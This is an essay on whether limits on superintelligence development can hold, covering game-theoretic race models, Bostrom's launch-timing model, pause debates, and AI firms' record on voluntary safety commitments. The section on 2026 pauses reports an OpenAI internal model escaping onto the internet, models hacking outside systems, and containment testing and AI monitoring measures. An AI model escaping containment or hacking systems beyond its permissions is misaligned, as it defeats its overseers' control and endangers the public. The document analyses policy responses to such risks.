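The first condition comes from the theory of repeated games. Suppose two countries choose each year whether to hold back or race. A country that races alone gets a payoff of T = 5 that year. If both hold back, each gets R = 3, and if both race, each gets P = 1. A country that holds back alone gets 0. In a single year, racing gives a country the higher payoff whatever the other country does.

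Over many years, each country can threaten to race forever if the other cheats once. Let δ be the weight a government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Permanent restraint is then worth 3/(1 − δ), while cheating is worth 5 now and 1 in every later year, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

A government that values next year at least half as much as this one will therefore keep the agreement. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham state the general result in *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games* that patient enough players can sustain an outcome they all prefer to the one they would reach in a single round.

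The LessWrong essay says this result requires some chance that the contest never ends, which is too strict. If outside events had a 10% chance of ending the contest each year, it would certainly end at some point, but the countries could still cooperate, though they would need a δ of about 0.56 instead of 0.5. The essay makes a better point when it argues that a country that cheats can end the contest by winning it. Beyond some level of capability, the leader's advantage might reinforce itself until rivals gave up, and a threat to race forever would then not deter cheating.

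The example can include this. Suppose cheating has a probability *q* of winning outright, which gives the cheat 5 every year from then on. Otherwise the rival notices after a year and both race. The condition for restraint becomes

δ × (1 − *q*) ≥ 0.5

If *q* is 25%, δ must be at least 0.67 for the agreement to hold. Once *q* reaches 50%, no amount of patience is enough. A payoff of 5 a year is modest for dominating the world, and with a larger one the agreement would break at a lower *q*.

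On the second condition, the essay argues that a secret superintelligence project could look exactly like ordinary product development or safety research until it succeeded. How well inspectors could detect such a project depends on what they can learn from chips and data centres. The author concedes to a reader that this hardware is easier to check than software, but objects that a compute ceiling only approximates the level of capability that matters.

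For the third condition, the essay assumes that governments can't estimate the chance of cheating, so they choose the option whose worst mistake would harm them least. A government that pauses may find that its rival has secretly won everything. One that cheats may get caught and suffer sanctions or military strikes, which the essay treats as a smaller loss. Cheating therefore looks safer than pausing. It looks safer still when a government knows less about its rival, so the fourth condition fails as well.

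This argument leaves out the worst mistake a racer could make, which is to win and then lose control of the AI. If a government thinks that would be worse than missing the prize, then under the same rule it should hold back. The author grants that the prize then becomes a lottery but keeps the conclusion, and tentatively suggests that American and Chinese firms develop AI together so that neither country wins alone.

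### When the winner can lose too

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, build that missing risk into a model. Most of them are philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, and Aguirre is a co-author. *The Selfish Moratorium*, by the university's Chair Ethics and AI, compares the race to superintelligence with the Manhattan Project. The physicists who built the atomic bomb understood how it worked and knew that it would devastate its target. A superintelligence, by contrast, could work extremely well and still turn against its makers.

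In the model, two countries each decide whether to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner has raced, there is a 15% chance that its AI escapes control, in which case both countries lose C. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. Racing against a paused rival improves a country's chance of winning, but by less when the route to superintelligence is more uncertain.

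Their formulas give the following thresholds for two evenly matched countries, stated as the harm from losing control divided by the value of a safe win.

| Situation | Both race if C is below | Each pauses even if the other races if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7), low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

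Between the two thresholds, joint restraint and joint racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the countries trust each other. An uneven contest is more troubling. Suppose uncertainty is low, the winner takes all, and the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both countries behave alike. Once C passes about 1.4, the leader does better by pausing, whatever its rival does. But the follower still gains by racing against a paused leader until C reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up.

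The model refutes the claim that racing must always be in a state's interest, but it gives much weaker support for a lasting limit. In the model, a country that "pauses" can still win, and if it does, its superintelligence is perfectly safe. The two countries are in effect agreeing to build superintelligence more slowly and safely. The model doesn't cover whether they would agree never to build it.

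Roussel and colleagues also treat the race as a single decision between two players, and they expect that adding more players would make restraint harder. They note that restraint depends on how much harm leaders perceive in racing. They think this perception is growing, but some of their evidence is out of date, including Biden's executive order. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven accepts that, judging by current investment and rhetoric, the major powers still expect to gain more by racing.

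Leaders might also come to fear dangers of winning the race that don't depend on losing control of the AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China might start a preventive war before the United States could build superintelligence, and that an American monopoly on it could empower dictators at home.

### Regulating use and regulating development

The physicist Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, expects states to keep racing. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) distinguishes regulating the use of AI from regulating its development, which people often combine. Governments can regulate how people within their borders use AI, for example in hiring, lending or medical diagnosis, and many already do. Regulating the development of ever more capable models is a worldwide task, and Koonin sees three obstacles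 to it.

One argument that no limit will hold is that compliance is hard to verify. A nuclear programme needs special materials and large industrial plants that inspectors can find, whereas a data centre training a dangerous model may look like one that forecasts the weather. Anyone with access to the finished model can also copy it in seconds.

Another obstacle is self-interest. Koonin argues that states keep agreements when compliance is easy, and that climate treaties have repeatedly fallen short because they require immediate sacrifices for distant, shared benefits. AI also brings military power, which increases the temptation to cheat. He expects democracies to comply visibly and authoritarian states to treat compliance as optional.

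The last obstacle he describes is AI's usefulness. Unlike giving up nuclear weapons, limiting AI would mean giving up benefits such as better cancer diagnosis and higher crop yields. Doctors, farmers and software developers would have reasons to oppose a limit, and he doubts that any government could resist them indefinitely.

Koonin overstates the first problem when he writes that a determined developer needs only a credit card and a cloud account. Those may be enough for a modest model, but not for the enormous number of chips that the most capable models need. His second argument assumes that more capable AI always makes a state stronger, which Roussel and colleagues dispute.

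The third seems the most serious for a regime meant to last decades. Voters would see the benefits they were missing but not the catastrophe they had avoided. Aguirre answers that specialised tools could still provide most of the benefits. That would help, but every year researchers could point to some disease that a banned model might have cured, and nobody could prove them wrong.

Koonin recommends that the United States require its developers to keep detailed safety records that government can inspect, strengthen defences, and fund research into how models work. He also wants the country to stay at the frontier and to limit treaties to narrow subjects such as AI-designed biological weapons and attacks on nuclear command systems. In a companion paper for the same institution, the historian Niall Ferguson draws the opposite lesson from the Cold War and wants a US-China détente built on AI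 arms control.

### The lives that a delay would cost

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that superintelligence might cure nearly everything that kills them, including ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if the probability *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

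(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means any risk below about 97%. The answer depends heavily on the promised gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which the risk of catastrophe declines. Life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place when the remaining risk has fallen to

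(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

At that point, further safety work would save fewer expected years of life than people would lose by waiting for it. The formula gives these results:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 25% | 8% | 3.3 years | 6.5 years |
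| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

When safety research is very slow, the optimal choice in the model is to launch at once unless the initial risk is extreme, because waiting reduces the risk so little. The third row uses the same figures as the earlier example of a slowdown, in which getting a 20% risk below 1% took eleven years. Under Bostrom's formula, the optimal launch comes after little more than three years, when the risk is still about 8%.

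More elaborate versions add a preference for earlier benefits, a better quality of life after launch, aversion to risk, and safety tests. These additions change the best launch dates, but a very long delay is rarely best. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then study the system itself. His rough conclusion, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is that developers should reach that stage quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. This would count against a permanent limit but is compatible with a short slowdown at the critical stage. Bostrom adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

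In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

The main objection is that the model counts only the lifespans of people now alive, so human extinction counts as some eight billion early deaths and the loss of all later generations counts for nothing. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that if future people count too, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one critic added that living people care whether humanity survives them, so the model misrepresents even their interests. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this way of counting as the whole truth, but thinks it deserves some weight. That is reasonable, but it means the 97% figure isn't enough to determine what governments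 should do.

Other readers pointed out that the model leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as a small group using an obedient superintelligence to hold everyone else in servitude. Including them would lower the acceptable risk.

Medicine could also improve without superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees that this would justify waiting longer. If ordinary research and specialised AI doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the 3.3-year wait in the table would become 5.7 years. A limit that exempted medical AI would therefore lead to fewer deaths than his main figures imply.

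### Unused hardware and a sudden jump

Belrose worries mainly about what happens when a pause ends. When she wrote, the computing power that a dollar buys had been doubling about every two and a half years. If a ten-year pause stopped developers from training larger models but left chip design alone, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power when they resumed, or 256 times as much after a 20-year pause. They could then make a sudden leap in capability instead of advancing in smaller steps and correcting mistakes along the way. Bostrom lists the same danger and a more extreme one, that a pause might last until superintelligence could run on consumer hardware, when nobody could regulate it.

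A reader objected that nobody proposes to remove every limit at once. A regulator could, for example, let the largest permitted training run grow fourfold a year. Developers would then need about two and a half years to use up a sixteenfold backlog, even as hardware improved. Belrose had anticipated this reply and doubted that politicians would produce such a careful schedule, since the end of a pause would probably become a partisan fight. Controls on chip production and AI research, like those in the MIRI draft, would shrink the backlog but would also make the limit more intrusive.

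She also argued that alignment researchers need advanced models to test their ideas. Before 2020 they had nothing like a general-purpose AI to study, and she thinks much of their theoretical work led nowhere. This argument and Amodei's similar objection to a pause in 2023 are both weaker against a limit at today's level.

Her remaining argument is that a pause would drive the least cautious researchers abroad and tempt other governments to try to take the lead. This applies only to a partial pause, and supporters of a treaty largely agree that one would have these effects.

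### A temporary ban that never ends

Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, thinks people underestimate how long a pause might last. In 2023 he gave a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years through laws with no fixed end date. Legislators might intend a long delay from the start, or they might keep extending a short ban. Germany shut down some of its nuclear power plants for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the shutdown became part of a complete phase-out. Regulation can also become so strict that it works like a ban. Building nuclear plants remained legal in the United States, but its nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990.

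AI may be especially prone to this because the main fear is that a model will hide its intentions. If developers have to prove that it isn't doing so, they might not succeed for decades. Bostrom writes that a ban could also drag on because the people in charge, and then their successors, may always be healthy enough to prefer a little more delay. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but is less sure about an international body with sole control over the timing.

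Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Barnett expected enforcement to become harsher as training gets cheaper. He thought training human-level AI might eventually take only 10²⁴ operations, which cost about $1 million in 2023. Within a few decades, stopping everyone who could afford that, and everyone working on better algorithms, might require something like a global police state.

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's account of a 2023 debate in which Barnett and Belrose took part, finds the fear of a police state far-fetched. Alexander argues that treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or don't keep them, and that voters who disliked AI would still refuse to give up their laptops. David Manheim, another participant, pointed to the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning, which haven't led to tyranny. These are good replies, but Alexander's implies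 that the limit wouldn't last, because governments would abandon it before it became oppressive.

The record of past moratoriums is mixed. Biologists adopted one on recombinant DNA research in 1974 and soon lifted it. A 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground led to a lasting treaty, which few people now regret. A ban that becomes permanent is a failure only if it outlasts the danger. An agreement that lapses unless its members renew it, like Finke's, reduces that risk but may end too early.

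Waiting could also be an irreversible mistake of the kind Aguirre warns about, and the harm may go beyond the deaths that Bostrom counts. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. But he thought that without AI, there was a better than even chance that within a century humanity would either be in steep decline or have died out, most likely from engineered diseases. So he favoured short, well-timed pauses over a lasting ban. His figures are personal guesses, and they compare AI with no AI. A limit just below superintelligence would leave people with systems that could help detect new pathogens and design vaccines, but could also help an attacker make the pathogens.

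## Whether AI companies keep to voluntary limits

Frontier developers have been making promises about their own conduct since 2023, so there is now some evidence of what they do when keeping a promise goes against their interests. Much of the argument about limits rests instead on guesses about what companies would do under them.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. The company promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for the safeguards it had ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

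The details changed more often. Anthropic promised in 2023 to define level 4 before training any model that needed level 3, but later dropped the promise. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six.

A more serious test came in May 2025, when Anthropic couldn't rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would give novices real help with biological weapons. Anthropic kept its word on an important product and released the model with level 3 safeguards, including filters that use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions. But eight days before the release, it had made the promise easier to keep by narrowing the security standard. Its security measures no longer had to stop employees from stealing the model's weights if they already had access to the systems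 that handled them.

The promise to pause lasted until 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company replaced a binary trigger with more flexible responses. A board member defended the change as avoiding "tying [ourselves] to the mast". An executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". TIME reported that Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

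These are respectable reasons, and they match what the industry's employees said in July about how hard it is for one company to slow down alone. But Anthropic already had rivals in 2023. A promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company, and competition is the main reason it would.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written with the help of a bot, quotes Anthropic as saying of the stricter recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

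### What happened when Anthropic reached a threshold

The revised policy soon faced a test. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic reaches this threshold if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects two years of normal progress in one year, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain.

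Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated 1.97 from the company's figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

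Anthropic declared on 10 November, in an amendment to its stock-market filing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen current models do. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

Anthropic deserves credit for acting on a forecast, because evidence of faster research arrives late. A benchmark score reflects work that researchers finished months earlier, and Anthropic admitted in an earlier amendment that it had missed such an acceleration before. But outsiders can't check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

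Reaching the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The plans Zinner describes include recording critical development work, using AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by staff or AI systems, and testing safeguards more rigorously. Twenty days after the filing, Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next generation of models because its alignment and security weren't good enough yet. This is close to what the abandoned promise would have required, but Anthropic's leaders chose the delay and its length, and can end it when they judge alignment and security sufficient.

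### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI had earlier made its promises more conditional. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, rated each model's risk from low to critical in four areas. OpenAI promised not to release any model that still scored above medium with safeguards in place, and to stop developing any that still scored critical.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework. It stopped tracking persuasion as a main danger and added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before using the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have actually changed and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

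Those conditions make the clause better than loosening the rules without saying so. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them, and one company's use of such a clause can prompt another company to use its own. If one careless company releases a dangerous model, a second may relax its rules a little in response, and a third can then cite the second to justify relaxing its own. Each can truthfully say that it remained safer than the company it was reacting to.

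OpenAI also broke a promise that had no such clause. In July 2023 it pledged to devote, over four years, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. Less than a year later it dissolved the team responsible, after both of the team's leaders had resigned. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team never received the promised share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. This was one of the few early promises that required a company to divert a large and measurable amount of resources from training and running its products.

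### Counting the Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. Four more companies joined later. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with published frameworks, or 60% of the signatories. The twelve included all the leading US developers, although xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published only a draft by the deadline.

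The 60% figure only measures whether companies published a framework. A company could publish a weak framework, or ignore a strong one, and still be on the list. The commitment not to develop a model whose risks the company can't control is much more demanding, and Anthropic's decision to drop its pause promise is hard to reconcile with that commitment.

Disclosure has been patchy even among companies with frameworks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took weeks to publish a full safety report. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

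*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored sixteen companies on the promises each had made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have had good security without disclosing it, so the scores partly measure openness, but the public can take little reassurance from promises that outsiders can't check.

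### The pauses of 2026

Between August and November this year, two leading developers each publicly halted a major part of their frontier work for safety, which no leading developer had done before this year.

| Company | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
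| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next generation of models | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve |
| Anthropic | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training |

OpenAI's September pause came after an internal model had escaped onto the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Altman said OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", although it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

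The pauses led to new internal rules, which OpenAI set out in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must make a safety case, an argument from evidence that a model is safe enough, and a review must take place before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. These measures will probably reduce risk more than the pauses themselves did, but OpenAI can still change them whenever it chooses.

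Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay. Besides postponing pretraining, it has reassigned dozens of technical employees from building more capable models to making them safer and more secure, and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The halt to general releases, which Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, has already delayed some launches. It is probably the most expensive of these steps in the short run, because Anthropic earns nothing from a model it isn't selling.

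Amodei calls a six-week delay in pretraining "very substantial" in so close a race. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would be nearly half of it. But the company is still doing research, and Lifland estimates that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the model's estimate is slightly low. Because its research continues, the company will also lose much less than six weeks of its lead.

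One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next few weeks on later training stages anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose a fake pause. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could better settle the question by comparing the company's computing schedule from before the decision with what it did afterwards.

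### Whether 14 days is enough

The waiting period has drawn the harshest criticism. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) assumes that six more generations of Claude will come between the start of full recursive self-improvement and the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Häggström, a mathematician, considers six a generous assumption. If nothing happens during each 14-day wait, the total delay is 84 days. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but he now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison.

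Häggström's calculation overstates the policy's benefit in one respect, because it ignores research done with the previous model. Gould and Bostock included that research in their estimate of 37 days. The day before Häggström wrote, Lifland published an estimate that keeping a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He called the delay "non-negligible" and saw some value in practising the technique.

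Anthropic presents the wait as an experiment that it may lengthen, so it is a little unfair to judge it as the company's whole plan. Häggström's deeper complaint is that Amodei wants everyone to wait 60 to 90 days but won't do so alone. He argues that someone who may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever others do. He supports what its advocates call "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Scott Alexander opposed it in *Against SURA*, to which Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin replied.

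In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley gave an argument against stopping alone. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic reaches superintelligence first, and a 60% chance when a rival does, he argued, then Anthropic would make the world less safe by dropping out.

This depends on what else a stop would achieve. Suppose it might persuade everyone to slow down, and that things would then have a 95% chance of going well. If Anthropic is sure to come first by continuing, stopping is better only when the chance of persuading the others is above

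(0.80 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) ≈ 57%

If Anthropic has only an even chance of coming first, continuing gives a 70% chance of a good outcome, and the figure falls to about 29%. Even that seems high, because Anthropic's rivals would gain customers if it left. But the argument also relies on Anthropic's own estimate of how much safer it is than its competitors, and every company in the race has a reason to overestimate this.

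### The White House accord

On 29 September, in the middle of OpenAI's second pause, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

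1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.

2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.

3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.

4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

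The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu reported that Amodei called it only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks took it to mean that the companies had accepted responsibility for safety. The text leaves room for later laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering them.

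This is a sensible design for internal control, and banks use something similar. But the accord covers how a company supervises itself and sets no level of risk at which the company must stop. A developer could have all four layers working well and a fully informed board, and still decide to train a model that its auditor considers dangerous.

Some of the signatories' actions since the signing are consistent with the accord. Anthropic admitted METR's evaluators in October, and OpenAI tightened its internal controls. But neither step should be credited to the accord, because Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators more than two weeks before the signing, and OpenAI had its own security failure to address. Better evidence of the accord's influence would be a change at a company with no such plans, such as a new outside auditor at xAI or a board committee that overruled the chief executive.

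### What makes companies keep or drop a promise

Companies have mostly kept promises to test models, publish documents and add safeguards, though sometimes late or after softening the terms. OpenAI's pledge of computing power failed within a year. Companies have also weakened or withdrawn written promises to stop. In 2025, OpenAI made its requirements depend on what rivals do. In 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which had not yet forced a halt in any publicly known case. When companies did pause, they made the decision at the time, and most of the pauses had a foreseeable end from the start.

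Both companies said they loosened their commitments because of rivals. That pressure hasn't eased. Constantin reported that the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top" instead, partly through recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. This may well spread audits and safety research, which reduce a company's lead only slightly. It is less likely to spread long pauses, because a rival that doesn't pause gets ahead.

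Investors have been more tolerant of delay than one might expect. Anthropic's shares had slipped below their $83 offer price a week before it announced a six-week delay, according to Parekh. On the day of the announcement, ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported, they rose 15.9% to close at $106.45. It's unclear whether the delay contributed to the rise, because there had also been rumours over the weekend of a breakthrough by Anthropic in breaking encryption, which Nolan (2026) described in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One day's trading also doesn't show how shareholders would react to a delay of a year.

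Investors couldn't do much about it by voting. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026) explains the voting arrangement in the company's filing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold it through a holding company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. The co-founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

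This protects the founders from shareholders who want more speed, but it doesn't stop the founders from abandoning a particular promise. The trust already existed when Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, and a board member publicly defended the decision. An older press account, quoted in the discussion of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit*, predicted that the trust would have limited influence because the directors it chose would face much the same incentives as the other directors. Anthropic still needs investors' money, and a low share price would make it harder to raise more or to pay staff in stock.

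Staff have some power of their own because frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers. Several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested against recursive self-improvement outside its San Francisco headquarters, and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety, spoke to them. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Nolan presents the 60-to-90-day proposal and Anthropic's shorter trial partly as a response to such critics. Mowshowitz says Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

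## What self-regulation achieved in other hazardous industries

AI companies have been making voluntary safety promises for little more than three years, too short a time to show whether such promises can last for decades. Nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers, biologists and aircraft makers have policed themselves for much longer, with very different results.

### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the public lost trust in every other nuclear plant. A presidential commission told the utilities that obeying government rules wasn't enough, and that they should also set and police their own standards of excellence. Before the end of the year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

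According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, INPO staff and experienced people from other plants spend two weeks at each site every two years, watching the work and reviewing data. They report on the plant's strengths and weaknesses, and its managers reply with a plan for fixing the problems. INPO also gives each plant a numerical grade, according to a 2015 presentation by its former head (Ellis, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*). Chief executives then have to answer to their peers. One chief executive told Claims Journal (2010) that when INPO's head calls, "you call him back immediately". Between inspections, INPO analyses mishaps and warns the other plants about them.

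INPO has no legal power over the utilities. The title of Joseph Rees's history, *Hostages of Each Other*, suggests that they listened to INPO anyway because another serious accident at a badly run plant could have closed well-run ones too.

Insurance added to the pressure. Devanney, an engineer who writes about nuclear power, stresses a federal law he calls a "suicide pact", under which all operators share accident costs above one plant's insurance cover. But in 1979 the levy was at most $5 million per reactor for each accident, so the fear of losing public permission to operate was probably stronger. Insurance was linked more directly to INPO's evaluations through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-sponsored insurer that covers damage to plants and the cost of replacement electricity. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by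 Congress's audit office, found that this insurer received INPO's evaluation reports. Ellis lists insurance rates among the things that hold plants accountable.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can fine a plant or shut it down, reinforces INPO's peer pressure. Peer pressure alone sometimes failed. According to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, INPO's president warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant that its staff would not improve until management personally acknowledged the need for change. The plant kept running until 1987, when the NRC ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

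The results look good. No US reactor accident since Three Mile Island has been as severe, and Ellis's figures show that from 2007 to 2014 the typical plant was able to produce about 91% of its maximum output. How much of this is due to INPO is hard to tell, because every US nuclear utility joined, leaving none for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules in the same period. INPO and the NRC also did not catch everything. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten deep into the reactor's lid, although the plant had recently received top marks on all 17 of the NRC's performance indicators.

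INPO also keeps its reports secret, because it says staff would otherwise be less candid. GAO found about twelve cases in two years in which the NRC had published no notice of a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately. People living near the plants might not have known about these problems. Still, INPO has lasted, and in January 2026 one of its leaders told the American Nuclear Society, in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, that it was doing the same work in South Africa as in Illinois.

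### Chemicals

The US chemical industry also acted after a disaster. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans viewed the industry favourably. In 1989 its main trade association launched Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. It contained over 100 management practices but no pollution targets. Members graded their own progress, and the code did not require outside checks.

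Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study published in 2000. They used the emissions that 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, had reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. Then they calculated

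relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size and type

and asked whether members reduced this figure faster than other firms.

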